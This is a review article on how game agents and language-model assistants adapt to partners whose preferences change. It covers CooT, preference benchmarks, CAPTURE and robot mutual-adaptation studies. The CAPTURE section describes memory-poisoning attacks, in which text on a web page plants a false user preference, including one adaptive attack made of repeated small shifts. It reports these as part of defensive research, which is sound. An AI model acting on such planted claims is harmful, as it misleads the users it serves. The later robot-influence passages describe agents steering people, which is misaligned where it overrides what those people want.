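The Coordination Transformer, or *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), adapts to a partner without using types. It uses the same kind of neural network as a language model, and chooses each action based on a record of its last five games with that partner. The network doesn't change during play, so CooT adapts only through changes in the record, which is known as in-context learning.

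To train CooT, Wang and colleagues used simulated partners with private rewards, such as points for picking up onions. They paired each partner with a best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner, and selected 36 of these pairs. A training example consists of five games by one pair, a separately chosen moment from that pair's play, and the action the best response would take at that moment. CooT learns to predict the action. Because the moment doesn't follow on from the recorded games, CooT can't just continue the recording and has to use the games to work out what the partner is like.

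CooT starts with no recorded games with a new partner, then keeps the five most recent as they play. It improved over roughly the first 15 games with a new simulated partner. In the ring kitchen, it averaged 41 points when it remembered five games, 34 when it remembered one or three, and 36 when it remembered seven. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop at seven to outdated evidence.

Across five kitchens with unfamiliar simulated partners, CooT averaged 57% of the best response's score, while an agent trained by hidden-utility self-play averaged 44%. CooT's advantage varied by kitchen. In one where the players mostly keep to separate areas, CooT reached 96%, but a simple, memoryless imitator of the best responses reached 94%, so ignoring the partner barely lowered the score. In a ring kitchen with several recipes, CooT reached 50% and the imitator 10%.

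Thirty-six people then played eight rounds with each of four agents in the ring kitchen.

| Agent | Average score with people | Average score with simulated partners, same kitchen | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 38 | 18 |
| Trained with a varied population | 53.0 | 40 | 8 |
| Imitator without memory | 51.0 | 26 | 5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 40.5 | 41 | 5 |

In this kitchen, agents' scores with simulated partners did not reliably predict their scores with people. CooT did best with people, although it was not ahead with simulated partners. The agent that scored highest with simulated partners did worst with people, and the imitator scored nearly twice as high with people as with simulated partners. People may have worked around the imitator's faults, as Carroll and colleagues suspected happened in their study.

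Participants rated CooT's adaptivity at 3.1, barely above the 2.9 they gave the agent trained with a varied population. Nine participants commented that CooT adapted, more than for any other agent. One wrote that it got in the way at first but that playing together became smoother, while another found it increasingly confusing.

### When the partner is swapped

Wang and colleagues also tested how CooT adjusts when, after a few games, they switch its partner without warning. They used three simulated partners in the ring kitchen. The "active" partner loses points for staying on the same tile, the "still" partner gains points for doing so, and the "dish-averse" partner receives a large penalty for taking a dish from the dispenser. The researchers counted how many games CooT needed to get back to the score it normally earned with the new partner.

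| First partner | Second partner | Games to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Still | 6 |
| Still | Active | 5 |
| Active | Dish-averse | 6 |
| Dish-averse | Active | 2 |
| Still | Dish-averse | 2 |
| Dish-averse | Still | 1 |

CooT takes 3.67 games on average and six at most. At the human study's pace of about 40 seconds per game, that would be about two and a half minutes and four minutes, respectively.

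The slowest recoveries took about as long as the old partner takes to drop out of the five-game memory, so CooT may have recovered because the old evidence was gone, without detecting that the partner had changed. The fastest recovery came in the first game after a swap, when the record contained only the old partner, so it is doubtful evidence of adaptation. CooT's way of playing with the dish-averse partner probably happened to suit the stationary partner. Wang and colleagues report no other agent's results on this test. CooT also serves only about two soups a game in this kitchen, so a single extra soup could determine whether it counts as having recovered.

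A swap between fixed partners is also easier to handle than a person whose preferences drift. After a swap, every new game is evidence about the same new partner, so CooT's record of the last five games is up to date within five games. But if a cook cares slightly more about tidiness in every game, and CooT gives its five remembered games equal weight, its estimate of the cook's preferences stays three games behind on average for as long as the drift continues. A change in the middle of a game is hard for CooT too, because a game enters the record only when it's over. TALENTS updates during the game, but a drifting person may spend a long time between two of its types, where neither learned response fits well.

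Unlike people, the simulated partners in these swap tests also never adjusted to the agent. Neither human study asked participants to change their approach partway through, so the evidence that these agents can adapt to a change of mind comes from simulations.

### What the partner is able to do

A cook may avoid heavy pots because of a burnt hand or because they dislike lifting them. An agent working with this cook hardly needs to know the reason to make the next soup. The reason matters more when the task changes, because a cook who can't lift a pot can't lift a crate of onions either.

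Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates what its partner can do and carries the estimate over to new tasks (*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*). The agent needs no practice partners, but it does need a list of possible capabilities, the goal of each task, the rewards for different ways of doing the task, and a program that can plan for both team members.

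After each task, the agent makes 500 guesses about which capabilities the partner has. For each guess, it plans how two people with those abilities would have shared the task, and it keeps the guess if the plan closely matches what happened. If 80 of 100 kept guesses include the ability to lift pots, the agent estimates an 80% chance that the partner can lift them. It assumes the partner has every ability with a probability above 50%, then plans the next task for both of them and carries out its own part.

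After five tasks in a simulated household, the agent correctly judged whether its simulated human partner had each of almost all 20 capabilities. At first, the partner had to correct about 75% of the agent's actions. This share fell below 30% with a partner who could do most things and below 5% with one who could do much less.

In a version of *Overcooked* with ten capabilities, the agent was still wrong about roughly two of them after five tasks. It assigned its simulated partners far fewer jobs they couldn't do, but with two of the three kinds of partner it needed correcting about as often as before. There are several good ways to make the same dish, and knowing what someone can do doesn't reveal which way they will choose. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest estimating preferences together with capabilities.

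When a simulated partner's abilities changed after five tasks, the agent adapted, and its error fell to about 10% of the list. But its estimate pools the surviving guesses from all past tasks without giving less weight to older ones, so the agent would probably take much longer to detect a change that came after fifty tasks.

Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people who were barred from certain actions, then tested whether the method could identify those actions. The original method did badly because people seldom followed the planner's route, so it often rejected correct guesses. An improved version compares each guess with up to 50 different plans and keeps it if any plan comes close. For the three sets of restrictions, this cut the error from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39%, and from 46% to 27%.

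That is a large improvement, but the starting point was poor. People with the first set of restrictions couldn't handle lettuce, onions or tomatoes, and people with the third set couldn't handle either of the two plates or deliver a dish. Each group lacked three of the ten capabilities, so an agent that assumed they could do everything would have an error of 30% in both cases, about the same as the improved method.

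## How well do language-model assistants keep up when people change their minds?

People can tell a language-model assistant what they want, whereas a game-playing agent has to guess it from its partner's movements. But the assistant still has to work out which situations each remark applies to, and for how long.

Suppose the cook from the soup kitchen uses an assistant to calculate quantities. In March, the cook writes, "Always give me amounts for forty portions." In May, the cook starts a food blog and writes, "Make that four portions, nobody cooks for forty at home." The next morning, the cook asks how many leeks to order for tomorrow's lunch. The assistant should still answer for forty portions, but if the cook then asks for help with a blog post about the same soup, it should give amounts for four. An assistant that always follows the latest remark will suggest a tenth of the leeks needed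 for the lunch, and one that sticks to the first remark will give the blog's readers a recipe for forty.

### Where an assistant keeps a preference

The simplest place to keep a person's preferences is the current conversation. A language model rereads the conversation each time it replies, so it has both of the cook's remarks. But nothing marks either remark as out of date or limited to the blog. Both also become harder to pick out as the conversation grows, and a new conversation doesn't include them.

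Many assistants therefore add a stored memory. A program writes notes about the user, updates them after later conversations, and retrieves a few before each reply, often by searching for notes that resemble the user's question. Each step can go wrong. The program may write "wants four portions" and leave out the blog. When it updates the notes, it may replace forty with four, or keep both numbers without recording which applies where. A search for leeks may bring up last week's leek recipe and miss the note about portions.

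An assistant can also keep several explicit hypotheses about the user, such as "wants forty portions for everything" and "wants forty at work and four for the blog", and give each a weight. This method fails when no hypothesis fits, or when one has gained so much weight that new evidence barely changes it, as happened to the agent that watched ten rounds of soup.

### Long histories and unstated preferences

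Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested how well models use preferences from the conversation itself. They released their benchmark, RealPref, in March and later revised it. A language model invented its 100 users and wrote their chats. The users reveal 1,000 preferences, and another 300 follow from these by analogy. Each of the 1,000 comes in four versions: the user states it outright, mentions it in passing, implies it through tone, or lets it emerge from experiences described over several sessions.

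The researchers then padded the chats with unrelated conversation, up to 247,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Finally, the user asked a question that the preference should affect, such as where to stay in Barcelona, without repeating the preference. Another model graded the answers.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did much better than the other five models, but their scores fell at every step as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They fell again when the researchers kept the length at 142,000 but moved much of the padding to the end, so the distance between the preference and the question matters too. Both models did worse when the user mentioned a preference in passing than when the user stated it outright, and worse still in the two versions that only implied it. Most of the other models' scores fell less consistently, perhaps because those models rarely used the preferences in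 the first place.

The hints were clear enough for people, who chose the right answer at least 96% of the time when they saw only the relevant part of the chat. Models had more trouble finding and using the hints in a full history. In one test, models judged whether a single suggestion suited the user, based on a history of 37,000 tokens and preferences that emerged from experience. GPT-5 mini was right 82% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

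Multiple-choice scores can be misleading. One model picked the right answer 56% of the time without seeing the chat, compared with 25% for random guessing. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options may contain it, so the right one stands out.

Models have similar difficulties with real conversations. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models extract facts and preferences about the user from 2,500 conversations between people and chatbots, each 6 to 249 turns long. The best two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, scored 0.67, where 1 means finding everything relevant and adding nothing wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 had also drafted the reference answers before people checked them, so its score may be inflated.

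GPT-4.1 mini found 55% of what users said directly but only 0.3% of what they implied. DeepSeek V3.2 found 54% and 47%, respectively, so better reasoning seems to close much of the gap.

### From a stored note to a reply

AlpsBench also tests the later steps. When a new conversation added to or changed what was known about a user, GPT-5.2 scored highest at updating the notes, at 0.78, and three other models scored at least 0.75. Models then had to find the one relevant note among many irrelevant ones. With 100 irrelevant notes, all seven models found it at least 89% of the time. With 1,000, DeepSeek V3.2 still found it 95% of the time and GPT-5.2 89%, but Llama 4 Maverick found it only 53% of the time. A keyword search found it 21% of the time, and a standard search by meaning 49%. A strong model that reads every note is more reliable than these searches but costs more.

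These models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested four newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on preferences about the assistant's own behaviour, such as whether it should ask before acting. The researchers created four simulated users based on anonymised television characters. Each user had 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months. The users never stated their preferences, but they reacted to what the assistant did. Each user changed five preferences during those months, for example after something the assistant did had an unwelcome result.

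The table gives averages across the four models. For the last two columns, the assistant had to get both halves right.

| What the assistant had | Chose the right behaviour | Right before and after a change | Right at work and in private life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50% | 11% | 22% |
| Notes found by search (three systems) | 50% | 11–15% | 20–22% |
| One file of notes, read in full | 59% | 25% | 14% |
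| The correct preference | 99% | 98% | 99.5% |

Random choice would score 45% in the first column. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22% on following changes when it had the file, no better than the average. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 changes.

Search failed mainly because it retrieved the wrong things. In a sample of cases, it gave the assistant a usable preference 7 times out of 334, while the file did so 60 times out of 111. One user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unasked. All the memory systems had stored the objection, but the searches returned the reminder or other past events without the objection, and the assistant again chose to contact the user often.

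The file caused the opposite problem. In a private session, a user asked the assistant to take one task at a time, and the file recorded this as a general rule. The assistant then usually took one task at a time at work too, where the user wanted it to organise several topics together. This is the same problem the cook had with the blog, and it explains why the file helped when preferences changed over time but hurt when they differed between settings.

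### Real changes and planted ones

Attackers can exploit a memory that accepts changes by planting false ones. Suppose the cook's assistant reads a web page that says "The user now wants four portions for everything." If the assistant stores this as a preference, the kitchen will run out of soup. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, September 2026) describes a system that tries to distinguish such planted claims from real changes of mind.

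They define four kinds of real change. In an abrupt change, a new preference replaces the old one at once. A gradual change unfolds over three to five pieces of evidence. In a recurring change, the user switches two or three times between two earlier preferences. In a context switch, two preferences hold at the same time in different settings, as when the cook wants forty portions in one setting and four in another.

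Two simple defences are to consider how recently the user confirmed the old preference and where the new claim came from. Hossain and colleagues prove that any rule using only these two clues must satisfy

planted claims accepted + real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Both terms on the left are rates. δ (delta) measures how well the clues separate planted claims from real changes when the attacker imitates real changes as closely as possible. It is 0 if the two look identical and 1 if they never look alike. If δ is 0, a rule that accepts every real change must also accept every planted claim.

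CAPTURE therefore considers the whole history. A small language model turns each message into a claim, noting its source, the settings it covers and whether it sounds permanent. A second component, trained on labelled examples, then decides whether to keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to a particular setting, replace it, ask the user, or quarantine the claim. A quarantined claim can't affect replies, and the system drops it after 14 days unless further evidence supports it. The system asks the user when it is too unsure which action to take, at most about once every twelve interactions.

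The system also loses confidence in some memories faster than others. It multiplies its confidence in a memory by e^(−γt), where *t* is the number of days since the last supporting evidence. The rate γ (gamma) is 0.01 for lasting preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a setting and 0.5 for passing goals. After nine days without supporting evidence, confidence falls to 91%, 41% and 1% of its original level, before a learned adjustment. The system replaces a lasting preference only after at least two confident messages from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session.

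To train and test the system, Hossain and colleagues generated 2,400 conversations of 12 to 20 turns. Some contain real changes in preference, some contain sarcasm or typing errors, and some contain planted claims. The results below come from 480 conversations with 96 simulated users who were not in the training data.

| Method | Real changes followed | Sarcasm and other noise accepted | Planted claims that altered a reply |
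|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent remarks | 86% | 41% | 52% |
| Trust only the user's own messages | 74% | 20% | 20% |
| Standard neural network with the same training labels | 82% | 12% | 16% |
| CAPTURE | 84% | 9% | 12% |

The standard network performed almost as well as CAPTURE, so most of the improvement comes from the labelled training examples. The rule of trusting only the user's messages failed most often when users pasted in text that an attacker had written, because the planted claim was then in the user's own message. These attacks succeeded 44% of the time against that rule and 18% of the time against CAPTURE.

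An attacker with a copy of CAPTURE's trained network raised the overall attack success rate to 25%, about the same as the 22% against the rule that trusts only the user. Some attacks succeeded by repeatedly asserting a small shift in preferences, which looks just like a gradual change of mind.

Hossain and colleagues also measured how far each method's chosen reply fell short of the best available one after a real change. For abrupt changes, CAPTURE did no better than a method that favours recent remarks, with a shortfall of 0.26 for both. CAPTURE did better on gradual changes (0.23 against 0.28), context switches (0.28 against 0.35) and recurring changes (0.31 against 0.39, although another part of the paper gives CAPTURE's figure as 0.27). In context switches, CAPTURE correctly limited the old preference to one setting 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a memory that replaces old claims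 with new ones.

Forty people then used a plain assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, they marked every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, tied to a context or wrong. The researchers replayed these conversations to each system, adding six planted claims per person. A judge model rated CAPTURE's replies better than unpersonalised ones 67.5% of the time, compared with 63% for the memory that replaces old claims. Planted claims succeeded 12% of the time with CAPTURE and 28% with the other system. Participants rated CAPTURE's replies 4.1 out of 5 and the other system's 3.8.

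These histories are real, but nobody talked to CAPTURE. When it asked a question, the participant's earlier label supplied a perfect answer. The replies also came from small models with about 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence of how much a leading model would gain.

*HorizonBench* (2026), an outside benchmark, includes the user's old preference among the possible answers, so a system that picks it has failed to update. CAPTURE revised its beliefs correctly 78% of the time, compared with 79% for a method that favours recent remarks. CAPTURE was better at resolving contradictions (72% against 58%). The benchmark contains no attacks, so caution is less of an advantage.

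### Keeping several explanations open

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps five weighted hypotheses, each describing what the user may want in the current conversation. When the user chooses between several replies, a language model estimates how much someone who fits each description would like each reply. The system converts these scores into choice probabilities with the same kind of noisy-choice formula as before, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If the cook keeps picking short replies, "wants only the amounts" gains weight at the expense of "wants the technique explained". The system also revises the descriptions as evidence arrives and replaces near-duplicates, so it can consider explanations that weren't in the original five.

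At the end of a session, the system blends the new weights into a long-term store:

new stored weight = (1 − α) × old stored weight + α × session weight

α is larger when the session had more informative choices and left a clearer favourite. Three such choices with a moderately clear result can give an α of about 0.67, so one short session can outweigh everything before it. Topic labels help to keep a preference about blog posts from spreading to kitchen orders.

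Shen and colleagues compared HyperTrace with a running profile of up to ten bullet points, using GPT-5 for both. On recorded choices from 50 real people, HyperTrace predicted the preferred reply 61% of the time after 20 turns, against 54% for the profile. With 50 simulated users, the figures were 38% and 30%. The profile's performance dropped sharply when people began a new session, while HyperTrace's was steadier. Without its long-term store, HyperTrace scored 55%, so its five weighted hypotheses alone were barely better than the profile.

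The method costs about 2.8 cents per turn, or 1.3 cents in a slightly less accurate version that gives easier steps to cheaper models. Its main limitation is that it learns only from explicit choices between replies, which most conversations don't contain. It still worked well when the researchers hid 80% of those choices, but it can't learn from a complaint such as "too long".

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

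An assistant may fail to use a preference even when it can find it in the conversation history. In RealPref, with a history of 142,000 tokens, a one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences improved the GPT-5 models' answers about as much as searching the history did. The models could evidently find the preferences but often didn't use them unless reminded. At 247,000 tokens, search helped more than the reminder, which suggests that finding the preferences had also become difficult.

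*STALE* (2026), a test with 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory invalid, likewise found that models may recognise that a memory is outdated without applying the update. Questions that assumed the old information was still true also easily misled them. For example, a cook who has stopped using cream might ask out of habit how much cream to order, and the assistant may simply calculate the amount.

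Models don't always follow a user's preference well, even when they are given the right one. In the October tests by Li and colleagues, models given the user's preference almost always selected the right setting. But for the five hardest settings, such as brief replies or hidden reasoning, only 59% of their replies followed the preference well. For example, one model selected the hidden-reasoning setting but then added a section giving three reasons for its answer.

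Models also apply preferences where they shouldn't. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations in which the same preference should guide the answer in one case but not the other. When choosing from four replies, GPT-6 Astra handled both situations correctly in 58% of pairs and Claude Opus 5 in 66%. When the models wrote their own replies, those figures fell to 18% and 9%. The highest score among the eight was 18%, and every model used the preference in both situations in at least 71% of pairs. The two tasks are scored differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

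In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn when given a list of options. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later. The judge counted this as a failure, though some coffee lovers would welcome the advice. The scoring also left out replies that offered one option for each situation, which can be a sensible way to handle doubt. A stricter instruction to check whether a preference applies raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 18% to 27%, so prompting helps but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

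### What simulated users leave out

RealPref, PairPref, HorizonBench and the tests by Li and colleagues all use invented users, as does most of the evidence for CAPTURE. This lets researchers know exactly what a user wants and when that changes. But *UserToolBench* (2026) warns that synthetic conversations may lack the hesitations, corrections and wandering topics of real ones, and Xiao and colleagues found synthetic users too explicit. Both problems could make a change of mind easier to spot in a test than in a real conversation. On the other hand, a real person can notice a mistake and explain what they meant, which a test with a single final question doesn't allow.

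AlpsBench used real conversations, but GPT-5.2 wrote the later dialogues that required an update. HyperTrace used real people's choices, but its tests didn't record whether those people had changed their minds. The 40-person CAPTURE study comes closest to showing how real preferences change over time, but its participants never saw an assistant respond to those changes. None of these studies shows how well a leading model keeps up with a real person who changes their mind and can correct the model.

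## What happens when the person is adapting to the agent at the same time?

Unlike a scripted partner, a person reacts to what the agent does. A cook who keeps bumping into the agent will try another route, and the agent may be changing its route at the same time.

Suppose the cook and the agent carry onions around a ring-shaped counter. The cook walks clockwise and the agent anticlockwise, so they collide. Next time, each copies the other's last direction, so the cook walks anticlockwise, the agent walks clockwise, and they collide again. If both keep doing this, they will collide forever, although either direction would work if they both took it.

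They settle on a direction only when exactly one of them switches. If each switches with probability *p* after a collision, the chance that the next round goes smoothly is

2 × p × (1 − p)

With *p* at 0.5, the chance is 50%, and the pair needs two more rounds on average to coordinate. With *p* at 0.9, the chance is 18%, and the pair needs five or six. Making an agent more responsive can therefore make the team worse.

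In mutual adaptation, each side's change can cause the next. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) describe a pilot study with 30 people in which the person and the robot swapped back and forth in 23% of cases, like two pedestrians who keep stepping into each other's way. Mutual adaptation is also called co-adaptation or co-learning, and Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) note in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* that researchers sometimes use these two terms interchangeably.

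### Estimating how willing someone is to switch

To avoid the chase, an agent needs some idea of how its partner will respond when the two disagree. Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model to provide this. In their example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that either the robot or the person faces the door. It is safer for the robot to face the door because its sensors can then see the exit, but the person doesn't know that.

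Each way of doing the task is a mode, a complete rule for what both partners do at every point. The model assumes that people consider only the last *k* steps, and it takes each partner's mode to be the one they followed most often in those steps. If the two modes differ, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α (alpha), which is their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. The model also allows a small chance of a random action.

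The robot can't observe α, so it assigns a probability to each of five possible values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Suppose it starts with all five equally likely, which makes the average 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each value by 1 − α if the person refuses to switch, which lowers the average to 0.25, and by α if the person switches, which raises it to 0.75. The robot then chooses between insisting and giving way by solving a decision problem in which α is the hidden part of the state.

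As a smaller example of this choice, suppose α is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.25. Winning the person over earns 4 points, and each attempt subtracts 1.4 points for lost time and goodwill.

| Refusals so far | Chance that α is 0.75 | Chance of a switch at the next attempt | Expected gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.375 | 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.30 | 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 |

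An agent that looks one step ahead insists twice and then yields. Looking further ahead wouldn't change that, because each refusal makes the next attempt less promising. Looking further ahead could matter if the pair had ten tables to carry, since what the agent learns from the first would help with the other nine.

If the agent knew that α was 0.75, it would keep insisting, because each attempt would have an expected net gain of 1.6 points. If it knew that α was 0.25, it would yield at once. Because it doesn't know α, it wrongly gives up on the one in sixteen more adaptable people who happen to refuse twice, and it pesters most of the less adaptable ones without getting them to adapt.

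The length of the memory also matters. In the pilot study, the robot assumed that people remembered only one step. Suppose the person and the robot swap modes at the same moment, and the person then goes back to their original mode. The robot was following that mode a step earlier, so a robot with a one-step memory counts the return as a concession. It concludes that the person is adaptable and insists, although the person has just refused. With a three-step memory, the robot can see that the person has mostly followed their original mode. A much longer memory would make the robot slow to respond to a real change, and the number of states it has to plan for grows exponentially with the memory length *k*.

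### Insisting, giving way and trust

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the three-step version with 69 people recruited online, who turned a simulated table by clicking buttons. The table moved only if the person and the robot chose the same direction. All 69 had begun by choosing the riskier way to turn it.

One group worked with a robot that always insisted on the safer way, and everyone complied because they couldn't finish otherwise. A second group worked with the robot that estimated α, and a third with a robot that learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them, a method called cross-training. In the final round, 57% of the second group and 26% of the third used the safer way.

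People rated the robot that estimated α as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.048) and their satisfaction with the team didn't differ significantly. One participant called the insistent robot "stubborn". The robot that estimated α was not rated meaningfully worse than the cross-training robot on trust or collaboration, where "meaningfully" meant by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

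When a person and a robot move a table together, the robot has a reason to compromise because the table won't move if they disagree. It loses that reason when the person only steers and the robot does all the moving, because it could finish the job while ignoring them. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) studied this case with a robot arm and a joystick in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, and added a penalty for disagreement to the robot's reward. The better of two bottles was worth 11 points, the other 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32. Three such steps cancel almost all of the better bottle's one-point advantage, so a longer disagreement would lose the robot more points than the better bottle gains it.

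Each of the 51 participants chose a bottle for the arm to pick up first, and the researchers then designated the other bottle as better. With the robot that estimated α, 9 of 16 people steered towards the robot's bottle in the last of three trials, and 12 did so in at least one trial. With a robot that helped people reach the bottle they had chosen, only 2 of 17 changed their choice. A third robot always went for its own bottle.

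The robot that estimated α scored higher than the one that always followed and lower than the one that never followed. But because the researchers decided which bottle was better, that score measures how often the robot's choice prevailed. The trust ratings are more informative. People trusted the robot that estimated α (3.94 out of 5 on average) more than the one that never followed. They didn't trust it significantly less than the robot that always followed, although groups of 16 and 17 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

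Both experiments depend on the robot being right about the better way. In a real kitchen, the cook may refuse to switch because they know something the agent doesn't, such as that a health inspector is due. The model has only one way to interpret the refusal, which is as a sign that α is low. The agent then gives way, which is fortunate, but it learns nothing about the inspector and will try to win over the next cook in the same way. (Whether an agent should steer people at all, even when it is right, is a separate question.)

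Later versions of the model give the robot more ways to influence a person. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) mention one that adds spoken messages in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. In another, people may change their minds about which action is best as they see how the robot's actions turn out, so the robot can benefit from failing on purpose to teach them.

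### Learning the rule behind someone's reactions

Adaptability describes only how people move towards the agent's way of doing things, but they can also react in other ways. At the ring-shaped counter, for example, the agent might work with one of three cooks. The first always walks clockwise, so the agent should too. The second copies the direction the agent took last time, so the agent should pick a direction and keep to it. The third does the opposite of what the agent did last time, so the agent should switch direction every round so that the two always match.

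An agent that learns each cook's rule can plan around it. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, write the rule as

next strategy = f(current strategy, what happened this round)

The strategy is the cook's direction in the current round, and *f* is the rule for how it changes between rounds. The agent sees neither. An earlier method called LILI learns to predict the next strategy, but it assumes that everyone follows the same fixed rule. An agent that had learned to alternate with the third cook would keep alternating with the second cook and collide every time.

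RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent; Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops that assumption. One neural network, the encoder, takes what the agent saw, did and earned in its last few rounds (four in the simulations) and turns it into a short list of numbers that represents the partner's likely strategy in the coming round. A second network, the decoder, uses those numbers and the agent's movements in that round to predict the agent's rewards. Training adjusts both networks to make the predicted rewards match the real ones, so the numbers have to capture whatever about the partner affects the reward. The encoder needs several rounds because one round isn't enough to distinguish a cook who copies the agent from one who always walks clockwise.

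The agent chooses its movements based on these numbers, and training rewards it for its total reward over many rounds. If the way it plays now leads its partner to do something that earns the agent more reward in the next round, training strengthens that way of playing, even though nobody programs the agent to influence people.

Parekh and Losey had 22 people play a game of tag on a screen against agents using each method. In each round, the player hid somewhere on a circle, at most a quarter-turn from their last hiding place, and the agent had ten moves to reach them without seeing where they were. The agent caught the player if it ended up within half a radius of them. Both agents began with no experience and kept learning from one player to the next, for 15,000 rounds each. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI.

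RILI also seems to have influenced where people hid. The agent always started between the centre and the top of the circle, so it earned more when people hid in the top half. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often against RILI than against LILI.

Each person played nearly 700 rounds of tag against each agent. In real work the agent would need to learn faster, so Parekh and colleagues tested a version that had trained with four kinds of simulated partner. When it meets a new person, it retrains only its predictions about them and chooses from movements it already knows. A robot arm using this version pushed four coloured blocks towards a person, some closer than others, and the person stacked them. The robot earned points if the stack matched a target that the person didn't know about. Eighteen people each played 35 rounds, some with this version and the others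 with a rival method related to LILI. This version learned to space the blocks so that people built something closer to the target. The rival method often left all four blocks at about the same distance, and people stacked them more or less at random.

These results show that a robot can learn to influence people without a ready-made model of how they react. But the tag players were opponents, and the researchers had told the block stackers which rule to follow, such as building from the top down. The method also can't handle people whose reactions require a movement the robot never learned.

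### Why no agent can learn to cooperate with everyone

RILI identifies a partner's rule from a few rounds, so it can't identify sensible rules that take longer to show up. For example, a cook might count how often the agent has gone in each direction and choose the more common one. If the agent tries going clockwise after 500 anticlockwise rounds, the cook will keep going anticlockwise for more than 500 further rounds before following. An agent that gives up after 100 will have seen no sign that the cook would ever have followed.

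*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that this problem has no general solution. In the paper's game, an agent and its partner each choose one of *N* actions every round, and the agent scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. The agent knows the scoring but not how its partner will react. The proof compares the agent's long-run average score with what it would have earned by choosing the best single action in every round.

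Learning to cooperate is obviously hopeless with some partners, such as one who stops cooperating for good after a single mistake. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude them by requiring the partner to be forgiving, which means that an agent that commits to an action forever must get the same long-run average payoff as if it had done so from the beginning, whatever has happened before.

Even so, every learning method fails with some forgiving partner. If the agent eventually settles on one action, the partner can choose at random until the agent has almost certainly settled, and then reward only an action that the agent was unlikely to settle on. With ten actions, the agent loses at least about 0.8 of a possible 1 point per round.

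If the agent instead never stops experimenting, its partner can work out how long it is likely to stick with each action and start to match it only after that. The agent then almost always moves on too early, sees only random choices from its partner, and matches one time in ten. If it had stuck with any one action, it would eventually have matched every time.

An agent might also decide at random whether to settle. The proof combines the two partners to deal with this case, and shows that the loss is at least

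½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ (delta) can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, this comes to about 0.32 points per round.

These partners have to know the agent's learning method in detail, and no cook behaves like that. If the agent isn't guaranteed to settle, the partner's strategy may even be impossible for a computer to carry out, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could cope with every computable partner. So the proof rules out a universal guarantee but gives little indication of how often agents will fail with people. In practice, then, an agent has to assume something about how its partner adapts.

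Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that people reason to a limited depth. At level 0, a person follows a fixed strategy. At level 1, they adapt to partners who follow fixed strategies, and at level 2, they also consider that their partner may be adapting to them. They left it to others to build a learner on this idea.

### Training with partners who adapt

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, built one. They used a version of *Overcooked* in which two players can make any of three salads. Each player contributes one ingredient, so they have to settle on the same salad without talking.

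The researchers first write a set of fixed policies by hand. They then train several partners with these policies, so that each partner learns to work out which salad is being made and help make it. Finally, they freeze those partners and train the agent with them. The agent isn't told which partner it has, and it learns how its actions will change what the partner does.

Biswas and colleagues also tried letting two agents learn together. These agents succeeded every time with the partner they had trained with, but only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs. Some of the new pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same salad, which suggests that they had developed private signals with their original partners.

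A theorem in the paper explains why nested training should avoid this. It defines a signalling convention as an arbitrary code that works only with partners who share it, and makes three assumptions:

- The hand-written policies at the bottom contain no signalling conventions.
- At each level, the agent earns the highest possible average score with at least two partners from the level below, drawn at random with equal chances, and some policy exists that works perfectly with every one of them.
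- The partners from the level below don't change while the agent trains.

The argument goes up the levels one at a time. If one policy could work perfectly with every partner, then any policy with the highest possible average must also work perfectly with every partner. Partners at the bottom level have no private code, so a policy that needed one would fail with them. Agents trained at level 1 therefore don't have a private code either, and the same reasoning applies to level 2.

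Much of the conclusion is built into the assumptions. The second assumption is the hardest to meet, because real training rarely finds the best possible policy. The theorem also covers only private codes, so an agent could satisfy it and still cooperate badly with people who adapt in ways none of its training partners did.

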